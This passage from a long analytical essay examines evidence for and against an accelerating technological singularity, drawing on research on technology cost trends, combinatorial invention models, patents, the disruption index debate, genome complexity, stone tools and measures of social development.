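The same method shows how uncertain a threshold date is, even when growth is exponential. In the data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. A forecast that it will reach a given level in 20 years would be uncertain by roughly seven years either way. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on much more than transistor prices, so its margin of error should be wider.

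The hindcasts also test for acceleration. If technologies generally sped up, forecasts that assume a constant rate would tend to be too pessimistic. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, and at long horizons actual progress was slightly slower than predicted. Using more past data, up to 16 years, also reduced the errors about as much as it should if the rates were constant.

This is good evidence against a general acceleration within a few decades. It doesn't contradict the century-long results of Nagy and colleagues, because a slow rise in the rate would be hard to see in series of 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond suggest that constant rates may hold only over 50 years or less. Their sample is also unbalanced, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Most of the prices for those 39 come from a book published in 1972.

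### The technologies that stopped improving

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, which they chose mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of how improving technologies behave, but the results can't show how often technologies improve. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive.

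Even the 66 probably give too favourable a picture. People collect long records for products that stay important, and products usually stay important because they keep improving. Aircraft speed was once a natural example of rapid progress. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, in the early 1950s the US Air Force was among the first to plot technological trends systematically, because it had to plan aircraft decades ahead. But the SR-71, which holds the speed record for crewed jets, first flew in 1964, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. Someone choosing an example now would be more likely to pick computer chips.

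A similar bias can affect a single series. Kurzweil's chart switches to a better kind of machine whenever one appears, so it never follows a failing technology for long. This is the right way to measure the best computer available, but it can't show that a successor will always arrive in time, because people are unlikely to make such a chart for a field in which none arrived.

The word "exponential" can also make slow progress sound dramatic. Most of the technologies that improved at a steady exponential rate in Farmer and Lafond's sample are chemicals, and they improved slowly. This undercuts the explanation in the book *The Second Machine Age*, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, that batteries haven't improved exponentially because they are chemical rather than digital. The typical technology in the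 sample became about 7% cheaper each year, and only five improved by about 30% or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

### From single technologies to technology as a whole

Even if each technology grows exponentially at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology as a whole depends on how one combines them. Adding up their capacity can make growth accelerate, as it did in the count of all the world's computer chips.

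Adding up costs has the opposite effect. A household might spend $50 on computing and $50 on haircuts. If the price of computing falls by 40% a year and the price of a haircut stays the same, the total cost of the same purchases falls by 20% in the first year, 15% in the second and less than 1% in the tenth. The total never drops below $50, even though the price of computing keeps falling at the same rate.

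Neither total reaches infinity at any date. As with Hanson's growth modes, a singularity would require an endless series of new technologies, each improving faster than the last. The change to electronic computing in the 1940s looks like one such step, but computing has improved more slowly since 2005. A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows a constant rate of improvement, but sustaining that rate may require a growing number of researchers, as it has for Moore's law.

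## Novelty in inventions, patents and scientific papers

The main reason to expect an endless series of technologies, each improving faster than the last, is that people make inventions by combining earlier ones. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of inventions.

### Why combinations could make novelty explode

The "adjacent possible" is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of online video sharing, which wasn't possible when internet connections carried 14.4 kilobits a second. Faster connections made it possible, and it then made other new things possible.

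The "theory of the adjacent possible" (TAP) turns this idea into an equation for the number of inventions, M:

M(t+1) = (1 − Σ)·M(t) + A₁·C(M,1) + A₂·C(M,2) + A₃·C(M,3) + …

Here Σ is the share of inventions that disappear at each step, C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i inventions out of M, and Aᵢ is the fraction of those choices that produce something new. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, or 1,023 combinations of any size from one to ten. Twenty can form 190 pairs, or more than a million combinations of any size.

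How fast M grows depends on which combinations count. If only pairs count, the yearly increase is proportional to M², which in continuous time gives the simple hyperbola with B = 1. If triples also count, the increase is roughly proportional to M³, so B is 2. Bellina and colleagues also solve the case in which combinations of every size count but each extra ingredient multiplies the chance of success by a constant α below 1. The sum over all combinations is then close to (1 + α)^M, so the rate of invention rises exponentially with the number of existing inventions. In continuous time this rate follows a hyperbola, while the total rises only as a logarithm.

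None of these versions becomes infinite if time advances in steps. Suppose there are ten inventions at first and each year adds 0.005·M², which is about 1% of all possible pairs. The table compares the continuous curve with the same rule applied once a year.

| Year | Inventions, continuous time | Inventions, yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 15 | 40 | 33 |
| 19 | 200 | 71 |
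| 20 | infinite | 96 |
| 25 | no value | 21,000 |
| 27 | no value | 24 billion |

*The TAP equation* (2022) treats the missing infinity as an artefact of dividing time into steps, whereas Bellina and colleagues regard the infinity itself as the artefact. The choice matters less than it seems, because the version with yearly steps still explodes, only a few years later. Something outside the equation, such as a shortage of people to try the combinations, would have to prevent this.

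Bellina and colleagues' continuous fits put the singularity in 2016 for Panov's milestones, 2048 for world output, 2058 for Modis's milestones and 2084 for population. The step version puts the next two of Modis's milestones in 2045 and 2065. But Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, while he counted from 2000, so they place the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves the singularity date for Modis's milestones to about 2038 and the next two milestones to about 2025 and 2045.

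They also show that a combinatorial model needn't have a singularity. In their model of US patents, the ingredients are technology codes, and a steady supply of new codes is enough to make the number of patents grow exponentially. With the fitted constants and today's 160,000 or so codes, one new code appears for about every 820 patents.

The TAP equation produces explosive growth because every new invention is immediately available for further combinations. The patent model lacks this feedback because its supply of codes doesn't depend on the number of patents. Combinatorial theory is therefore compatible with both explosive and non-explosive growth, so deciding between them requires looking at the records.

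### Two centuries of patents

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) analysed US patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, treating each technology code as one ingredient of an invention. A code can be quite specific, such as the one for using superconductors above 30 kelvin in measurement and testing. When existing codes can't describe an invention, examiners create a new one and reclassify older patents to match.

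The numbers of patents, codes and distinct combinations of codes grew exponentially until about 1870. New codes then became much rarer, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing together. Over nearly the whole period, about 60% of new patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used.

This is good evidence that inventors mostly recombine known technologies, but it also counts against the explosive version of the theory. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, and the number of possible combinations has grown faster than the number inventors have used. If the number of possible combinations alone determined the rate of invention, invention should have sped up as that number grew. Many combinations are useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrushes that Youn and colleagues mention. Someone has to find the useful ones and make them work, and the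 number of people who can do that grows much more slowly than the number of combinations.

The slowdown in new codes is harder to interpret. A classification that already covers most functions needs few additions, even if inventors are as original as before. Recent technologies may also not have their own codes yet, but that can't explain a slowdown that began around 1870.

Even a new combination may be a small step. Youn and colleagues call a combination "narrow" if all its codes come from one broad class of technology. Among patents with several codes, about half were narrow before 1930 and about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, but the share had returned to about half by 2010. This suggests that inventors have recently been combining more closely related technologies. But the patent on recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, took 20 of its 24 codes from a single class, so the distance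 between the combined technologies is a poor guide to an invention's importance.

### Heaps' law

Heaps' law describes how many different items appear as a sequence gets longer:

D = a·N^h

Here N is the length of the sequence, D is the number of different items in it, a sets the scale, and h is an exponent that is usually below 1. Many of a book's words first appear in its early pages, and later pages mostly repeat them. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) reports an exponent of 0.45 for texts from Project Gutenberg and 0.78 for tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. A tenfold increase in length therefore multiplies the number of different words by about 2.8 and the number of different tags by about 6.

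Tria and colleagues found exponents below 1 in texts, tags, Wikipedia edits and songs played on the music site Last.fm. They also found that novelties cluster more than they would if the same events were shuffled at random. After discovering one song, for example, a listener tends to try others by the same artist.

To explain both patterns, they used an urn of coloured balls. At each step someone draws a ball and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour, plus ν + 1 balls in entirely new colours if the drawn colour has never come up before. The new colours represent the new possibilities that a novelty opens up. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after N draws grows as N^(ν/ρ). With ν = 2 and ρ = 4, it grows as the square root of N. When ν is larger than ρ, it grows in proportion to N, and it can't grow faster than that because each draw reveals at most one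 new colour.

The adjacent possible can expand with every novelty even as novelties become rarer per event. Heaps' law relates the number of different items to the number of events, so growth per year also depends on how quickly events increase. If events increase by 5% a year and h is 0.45, different items increase by about 2.2% a year, which is slower but still exponential. If the number of events grew hyperbolically, both numbers would become infinite on the same date. Under Heaps' law, a singularity in novelty is therefore possible, but only if there is also a singularity in activity.

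The same limit applies to patents. The share of patents with a new combination can rise from 60% to at most 100%, so the number of such patents can't grow faster than the total number of patents for long.

Much of what Tria and colleagues measured was also new only to the person encountering it. A song counts as new when a listener first plays it, even if it is forty years old. Their exponents are good evidence about how people explore existing things, but weak evidence about how often anyone creates something new to the world.

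### Concepts in scientific papers

In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) looked for new concepts in the titles of 20 million papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. She split titles into phrases of up to three words, so that "mass-energy equivalence" counts separately from "mass" and "energy". Because a larger set of papers contains more phrases, she took samples of 10,000 phrases, each from about 3,000 papers, and counted the distinct phrases in each sample.

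The number of papers per year grew exponentially, doubling every 16 years in physics, 12 in astronomy and 19 in biomedicine. While annual output rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, the variety of concepts grew only by a factor of a few. Variety also didn't rise and fall with output. During the Second World War the output of physics papers fell to a fifth, but the variety of topics didn't shrink. In the 1970s output stagnated while variety grew faster than at any other time. Since the mid-1980s variety has grown more slowly in physics, though not in astronomy.

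Milojević concludes that science expands roughly linearly, which she considers closer to how textbooks and university courses grow. Her method separates breadth from volume well, and it was sensitive enough to reveal 46 medical papers that a database had filed under astronomy. But a sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones, so this measure could never grow exponentially for long. It measures how widely scientists spread their attention, and the total number of concepts in all papers could be growing faster. The result shows that counting papers greatly overstates how fast research broadens, but it doesn't establish a linear law of discovery.

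### Counting important innovations

In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then declined, which he took as a sign that technology was approaching a limit.

Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and didn't measure innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation takes place inside machines, where people don't notice it. Smart's point is plausible but hard to test, because unnoticed innovations could explain away any decline. The list may also be too thin in its last few decades, because historians need time to recognize what was important. This effect is the opposite of the recency bias in milestone lists, and nobody can tell from the count alone which is larger.

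Because Huebner divided by population, the decline he found doesn't show that innovation slowed down. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so even if the rate per person had halved, there would have been over twice as many innovations a year. If the decline is real, it does contradict the assumption behind Kremer's hyperbola that each person contributes at least as many new ideas as before.

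In 2021 the economist Bryan Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of US patents since 1840 instead of relying on a historian's list. A patent scored highly if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, which suggests it started something new. The highest-scoring patents came in waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. Neither Huebner's single peak nor a smooth acceleration fits this pattern well. Whether an analyst sees acceleration or decline could depend on whether the data end near the top of a wave or in a trough.

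### The rising cost of progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) ask how much research it takes to maintain a given rate of progress. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so it also reflects spending on equipment.

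Moore's law is their clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 onwards, which they treat as steady growth of 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at the main chip and equipment companies rose 18-fold. Because the growth rate didn't rise, research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Under their most conservative way of counting spending, productivity still fell eightfold.

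Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth (the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain) has fallen by a little less than half. Bloom and colleagues warn that such totals can mislead, because if the number of different products grows along with the number of researchers, each product may have no more researchers than before. They therefore look at single technologies, where growth in the number of products can't explain a fall in research productivity. According to the blog Nintil, a later study that applied the same method outside the United States also found falling research productivity.

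Chip companies also spent money on goals besides fitting in more transistors, such as saving energy, so the 18-fold figure may be somewhat too high. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a more basic objection, questioning why a constant percentage growth rate should be treated as normal. A doubling today adds millions of times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. There were about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, so each researcher in 2014 was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971, and by that measure ideas became far easier to find.

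Whether progress has become "harder" does depend on the unit, but the percentage growth rate is the relevant measure here because a singularity requires it to keep rising. Kurzweil expected growth rates to rise as successful technologies attracted more resources. Chips attracted 18 times the resources, but their growth rate stayed the same.

Research effort rose by about 14% with each doubling of transistor numbers, which was just enough to keep the growth rate constant. If that relationship continued to hold, growth would accelerate only if effort rose by more than that with each doubling. Companies can't increase spending indefinitely, but better chips might supply the extra effort if they could do a growing share of the research. The fall in research productivity is therefore strong evidence against automatic acceleration in the past, but it doesn't rule out acceleration under different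 conditions.

### Whether papers and patents are becoming less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Their study covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that US officials cited it in congressional hearings and speeches.

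They used the CD index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula:

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. Usually only the first five years of citations count. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. A score of 1 means that all the later papers counted cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

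A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as someone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Holst and colleagues found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1 in the data behind the 2023 study. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them from the study's charts, although they were still in the averages. When the team looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Records without references were more common in earlier years, which raised the early averages. When all scores of 1 were removed, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

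*Nature* published the critique together with a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works. Park, Leahey and Funk had already objected in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics drew their 100 papers from a different database with worse records. Of the 48 papers that also appear in the original database, 45 have their references recorded there, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. A fifth of the critics' full sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries, Dr. Seuss books and 456 *For Dummies* guides.

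Park and colleagues ran the critics' regression, which treats works without references separately, and still found that the index fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They compare the drop for papers to the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

Both sides may be partly right. The 2023 study reported declines of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so a remaining decline of 0.082 is about a fifth of the original result. For patents, roughly half remains. This comparison is rough because the regression also adjusts for other changes, but it suggests that a much smaller decline remains after the correction. The critics have also softened their claim. Their 2024 title called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the published title, as given by VUB (the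 critics' university in Brussels), is "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Vincent Ginis, who led the work, still says that almost the entire decline disappears, but adds that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that "citation inflation" also distorts the index. As more papers appear and cite more work, R tends to rise even if nothing else changes. In the example above, raising R from 12 to 32 lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.1. According to The Economist, Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. However, their data begin in 1995, after most of the reported decline.

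US law allows inventors to cite patent applications as well as granted patents, but the 2023 study ignored citations to applications. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The list isn't neutral, since Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors and the search started from papers that cite their work or three related studies. But some of the studies use no citations, so missing references can't explain their results. One, based on patent text, finds that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others find declines among car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints.

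Several of these results may reflect the ageing of one product or style. For example, phone makers' first product lines were their most disruptive, as we would expect once a basic design works. The next disruptive product may belong to a category outside the study. The exceptions in the list fit this explanation, since AI research became more disruptive after 2014.

In the 2023 study, the ratio of different words to total words in titles fell over time. By Heaps' law, that ratio falls as the amount of text grows, so it can be used to compare years only if each year's sample is the same length. Milojević used samples of equal size and found that variety rose.

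The index partly reflects importance. Park and colleagues report that 37 landmark patents identified by Kelly's group have an average score of 0.270, compared with 0.123 for an average patent. But a useful discovery can score low because it would strengthen earlier work instead of replacing it. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index as a measure of innovation.

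The number of disruptive works matters more to the singularity question than the average disruption score. One large study in the list by Wu and colleagues found that the share of papers with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science still produces breakthroughs, but a much larger scientific workforce isn't producing more of them each year.

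### What accelerating discovery would look like

Exponential growth in papers doesn't imply exponential growth in discoveries, because the number of discoveries per paper can change. If papers double every 15 years, the number published each year grows 16-fold in 60 years. If total discoveries grow as the square root of total papers, yearly discoveries grow only fourfold. If total discoveries grow as the logarithm of total papers, as in Rescher's law for first-rate findings, yearly discoveries stay constant. A falling yield has several possible causes, including harder problems and researchers splitting one result into several papers. Larger teams may also lower the yield, since Milojević found that physics papers with more than 100 authors covered only about 35% of the field's range of topics.

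A falling yield doesn't rule out acceleration either. The table shows a hypothetical series in which discoveries follow the hyperbola 800/(2030 − t), while papers double every 15 years.

| Year | Discoveries per year | Papers per year (1950 = 1) | Discoveries per paper (1950 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1990 | 20 | 6.3 | 0.32 |
| 2010 | 40 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 2020 | 80 | 25 | 0.31 |
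| 2025 | 160 | 32 | 0.50 |

Discoveries per paper fall for more than half a century, even though discovery accelerates throughout and is heading for a singularity in 2030. A researcher who looked only at this ratio in 2010 would conclude that science was in decline. Measures per paper, per person or per researcher therefore can't show on their own whether discovery is accelerating toward a singularity.

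In the table, discoveries per year double after 40 years, then 20, then 10, then 5. A record would show real acceleration only if it had several doublings, each taking less time than the one before, and researchers applied the same definition of a discovery to every period. None of the long records here shows this. Patents and new combinations grew at a fairly steady exponential rate, and the number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed. But most of these series end by 2020, so they can't show whether AI has since changed the pace.

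Even with a perfect definition of novelty, measurements would be delayed, because it takes time to see which discoveries matter. The usual CD index needs five years of citations after publication, so in the invented series the figure for 2025 wouldn't be complete until 2030, the year the curve becomes infinite.

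## Complexity measured in genomes, tools and societies

Modis calculated the complexity of a milestone from the gap that followed it, and Coren's law of information growth is based only on dates. Other researchers have measured complexity more directly, by counting functional DNA, the steps needed to make a stone tool, or the features of a state. Most of these measures can show plateaus and declines, unlike a list of milestones, which contains only advances.

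### Five points and the origin of life

*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) measures an organism's complexity by the length of its functional, non-repeated DNA. Total DNA is a poor guide because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do. Functional length grew exponentially over 3.5 billion years. The paper gives a doubling time of 376 million years, but its fitted line implies about 338 million.

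*Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006) fitted that line to only five points. All the genome sizes come from species alive today, each placed at the date when its group appeared. The last column gives the growth rate between each point and the next.

| Group | Appeared (billion years ago) | Functional DNA (million base pairs) | Growth per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
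| Prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3-fold |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 25-fold |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 | 3-fold |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 | 30-fold |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 | – |

The line has an R² of 0.97 and represents average growth of 7.8-fold per billion years, but growth was far from that rate in each of the four intervals.

The line, extended backwards, reaches a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Because the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere, took about 5 billion years to reach the complexity of bacteria, and arrived here as spores. They add that intelligent life may only now be appearing in the universe, which would explain why we haven't found any elsewhere.

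Only one of the five points represents prokaryotes, although life was entirely prokaryotic for its first 1.5 to 2 billion years. The biologist Eugene Koonin objected to this in a review published with Sharov's paper. He saw no evidence that the largest prokaryote genomes grew during that time, and thought that complexity rose explosively at first, then stalled until eukaryotes appeared. A line through the other four points starts 7.7 billion years ago and puts the first prokaryote genomes at about 63,000 base pairs, an eighth of Sharov's figure.

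Sharov replied that slower growth among prokaryotes would push the origin of life back even further. That follows only if complexity grew no faster before the first cells than after them, an assumption Koonin disputes. Another reviewer, Chris Adami, remarked that his marathon times also followed a straight line, but that he wouldn't use it to predict when he would break the speed of sound.

Sharov deliberately chose the groups whose genomes had grown most. He left out plants, partly because thale cress has only about a third as much functional DNA as a mammal, although flowering plants and mammals have the same date in his data. His line therefore shows how the maximum amount of functional DNA rose, but not how life in general changed.

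The functional share of a genome is also uncertain. Sharov counted 15% of mammalian DNA as functional, but only 5% is similar across the species he compared. Using 5% would give mammals 160 million functional base pairs, barely more than his figure for fish.

In *Earth before life*, Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) reanalyzed the same five points, correcting for errors in the dates. Such errors make a fitted line too flat, which pushes its starting point too far back. After they allowed for typical dating errors of 500 million years, the 95% range for the origin included 4.5 billion years ago. The corrected line still starts about 8.5 billion years ago, so the correction only barely removes the conflict with the age of the Earth.

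A different sample gives a much later starting point. *The tectonic cause of mass extinctions and the genomic contribution to biodiversification* (2012) fits an exponential to average genome sizes in seven groups, the oldest about 560 million years old. The curve doubles every 178 million years and starts from a single base pair about 5.5 billion years ago, still a billion years before the Earth formed. It reaches several hundred base pairs by 3.8 billion years ago, around the time life began on Earth, so the conflict would disappear if the first genomes were already about that long.

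*Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (Juckett, 2026) extends the trends in seven features back in time, including gene number, cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell. Their average starting point is 8.6 billion years ago. The features aren't independent, because larger cells take more energy to build, and the energy trend has only four data points. Juckett also assumes steady growth from early chemistry to modern life, so agreement among the starting points can't be used as evidence of steady growth.

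### Whether genomes grew faster than exponentially

Markov, Anisimov and Korotayev (2019), in *Relationship between Genome Size and Organismal Complexity*, compared several curves using nine points, one for each of nine groups. Each group is contained in the one before, from all living things to primates. They estimated the DNA that a group's members can't do without from the smallest known genome in the group, leaving out parasites and symbionts that live inside other cells.

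| Period (million years ago) | Smallest genome (million base pairs) | Doubling time (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000–2,000 | 1.3 to 9.2 | 710 |
| 2,000–1,250 | 9.2 to 19.6 | 690 |
| 1,250–575 | 19.6 to 68.6 | 370 |
| 575–540 | 68.6 to 342 | 15 |
| 540–220 | 342 to 1,695 | 140 |
| 220–65 | 1,695 to 2,215 | 400 |

This method can't show a decline. Every mammal is also an animal, so the smallest mammal genome can't be smaller than the smallest animal genome. Markov and colleagues note that many bacteria, birds and bats evolved smaller genomes, but the series can't show those reductions.

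Even so, the data don't favour a hyperbola. Among curves with two constants, Markov and colleagues found that an exponential fitted best. This is notable because Korotayev, one of the authors, found hyperbolas in population and milestone data. Their best fit overall was a double exponential, which has no singularity. The table gives the R² of these curves on the logarithms of the nine sizes, and adds an exponential with a single jump. (The paper reports 0.914 for the exponential and 0.979 for the double exponential, but these are correlation coefficients, which have to be squared to give R².)

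| Curve | Constants | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 2 | 0.69 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.84 |
| Double exponential | 3 | 0.96 |
| Exponential with one jump, 575–540 million years ago | 4 | 0.98 |

The jump version's squared error is more than 40% lower than the double exponential's, which probably justifies the extra constant, though there are only nine data points. The jump also has a known biological cause, since early vertebrates duplicated their whole genome twice, which could account for a fourfold increase out of the total fivefold. A duplicated genome contains no new information until the copies begin to differ, so much of this jump may not have been a rise in complexity at first.

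*Complication of Animal Genomes in the Course of the Evolution Slowed Down* fits the same nine points with an S-shaped curve that slows after the Cambrian explosion. Growth was certainly slower after the explosion than during it, but on average it was still faster than before. The curve has four phases with several separate rates, so nine points are too few to test it.

The genome series also stops being useful at the stage that matters most for a singularity argument. Sharov and Gordon concede that it shows no difference between a mouse and a human. They turn instead to brains, language, books and computers, and say that human functional complexity now doubles about every 20 years. That acceleration comes from changing the measure, since the growth of functional DNA didn't speed up in this way.

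### Stone tools

*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) counts the steps in 62 ways of making stone tools, from 57 sites. Scientific American reports that a 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia took three steps to make, while a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19.

According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), tools took one to six steps to make until 1.8 million years ago and four to seven from then until about 600,000 years ago, when the number began to rise quickly. Paige and Perreault compared these counts with those for tools made without cumulative culture, the process by which each generation improves on techniques it has learned from others. They conclude that cumulative culture probably began around the time of the rise.

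For 2.7 million years, more than four-fifths of the record, the longest sequence therefore grew by only one step. Toolmakers don't seem to have repeatedly lost the skill and started again. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap long enough to suggest such a loss between dated sites of the Oldowan, an early African tool tradition.

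A long flat stretch followed by a rise looks more like a change in growth rate than one smooth law. But the three maximums of 6, 7 and 19 steps also lie within about 15% of a weak power law that becomes infinite today, with the number of steps proportional to 1/(years before the present)^0.25. Three numbers are too few to rule it out, and a period with more surviving tools is also more likely to include an unusually complex one. Testing the curve would require later tools made of other materials, because it predicts only about 60 steps for a tool made 100 years ago.

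The count also gives easy and difficult steps equal weight, and it misses work in wood, hide and glue. ASU News mentions wooden structures and stone blades fixed to handles from the same period, which supports the timing of the rise but not the exact numbers. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues more broadly that no existing dataset is adequate for testing whether technology in general becomes more complex.

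### Hundreds of societies on one scale

Seshat is a databank on past societies, from Neolithic villages to states just before industrialization. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to ask whether different kinds of social complexity rise together. They reduced 51 variables for 285 societies in 30 regions to nine measures, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020, *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*). They then found the weighted average of the nine that best captured the differences between societies. This score captured 77% of the variation and almost always rose over time.

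This is good evidence that the nine features tend to grow together, but it doesn't show how fast they grow. The score has no natural zero and is often negative, so it has no percentage growth rate, which is needed to tell exponential from hyperbolic growth. The data also stop before industrialization, so they miss the period when growth should be fastest according to most accounts of a coming singularity.

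Shin and colleagues looked for patterns that the single score doesn't show. They found that societies first grow mainly in population and territory, then improve their writing, records and money, and then grow in size again. They call the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold, and suggest that a society can't grow much further until it handles information better. Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, peaked around AD 1200 just below the Scale Threshold. The Kansai region of Japan crossed the Information Threshold between AD 400 and 500, and its overall score rose almost twice as much in the next century as in the one before.

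The pattern resembles a series of stages, but the evidence for exact thresholds is modest. That evidence depends on a second score that captures only 6% of the variation, and Shin and colleagues identified the thresholds mainly by inspecting graphs. They also warn that the most complex societies may seem to converge because Seshat's categories, designed for pre-modern states, don't go high enough to tell them apart.

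*The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) sorted 271 societies from the Seshat databank into two broad types, which could indicate a single large step in complexity. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters but judged them a statistical artefact, probably caused by regions entering the databank at different levels of development. Further agreement between studies may add little evidence, since six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity listed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* use Seshat.

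Societies can also lose complexity. The maize-growing chiefdoms of the Mississippi region repeatedly switched between simpler and more complex forms. Shin and colleagues suggest that some societies collapse because they outgrow their ability to handle information, but Seshat is too small to test this. It usually records a region once a century, so it can miss a collapse followed by a quick recovery.

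### Morris's ceiling and his date of 2103

In *The Measure of Civilization*, the historian Morris (2013) tracks social development in the West and the East since the last Ice Age. His index adds up points for energy use per person, the size of the largest city, information technology and the capacity for war.

Rome scored about 43 points in the first century AD. The Western score then fell for centuries, and the East overtook it in the middle of the first millennium. China almost reached the Roman level around 1100 before falling back, and neither region clearly passed that level until the eighteenth century. A hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2027 would have risen about sixfold between AD 100 and 1700, but the higher of the two regional scores was nearly the same in both years.

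The plateau is the clearest evidence here against smooth acceleration in human societies. World population roughly tripled over the same period, so population growth didn't automatically raise the score. A law like Roodman's, which allows large random shocks, could fit the plateau, but it would make any singularity date much less certain.

By 2000 the West had reached 906 points. Morris extended twentieth-century growth rates and found that the East would overtake the West in 2103, when both would have about 5,000 points. That is the year two exponential curves cross, not a singularity. Morris nevertheless expects the twenty-first century to be a race between a shift in global power, a transformation of humanity and a catastrophe. As with Roodman's instability, very different outcomes would fit this forecast.

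The steep modern rise also depends on the scoring. Morris gives each of the four traits up to 250 points, based on the highest level reached by 2000. War and information technology accounted for 500 of the West's 906 points in 2000, but less than one of Rome's 43 points. Giving these two traits less weight would make the recent acceleration much smaller, and no weighting is obviously correct.

### Energy from stars to societies

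Chaisson's energy rate density is the energy flowing through each gram of a system per second. It has one physical unit, so it avoids the problem of weights. In *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), Chaisson defends it as a robust way to compare very different systems.

His figures separate stars from living things better than they separate living things from societies. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) gives a range of 0.01 to 100 ergs per second per gram for stars and galaxies. It gives plants and animals the same range as societies and machines, 1,000 to 100,000, so an animal can score higher than a society.

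A high energy flow also doesn't always mean greater complexity. Among mammals, energy use rises roughly as body mass to the power of 0.75, so a 20-gram mouse uses about eight times as much energy per gram as a 70-kilogram human. A burning match scores thousands of times higher than modern society. Chaisson applies the measure only to organized, functioning systems, which would exclude the match, but then someone has to judge what counts as organized before measuring anything. A computer that does the same work with less energy also gets a lower score.

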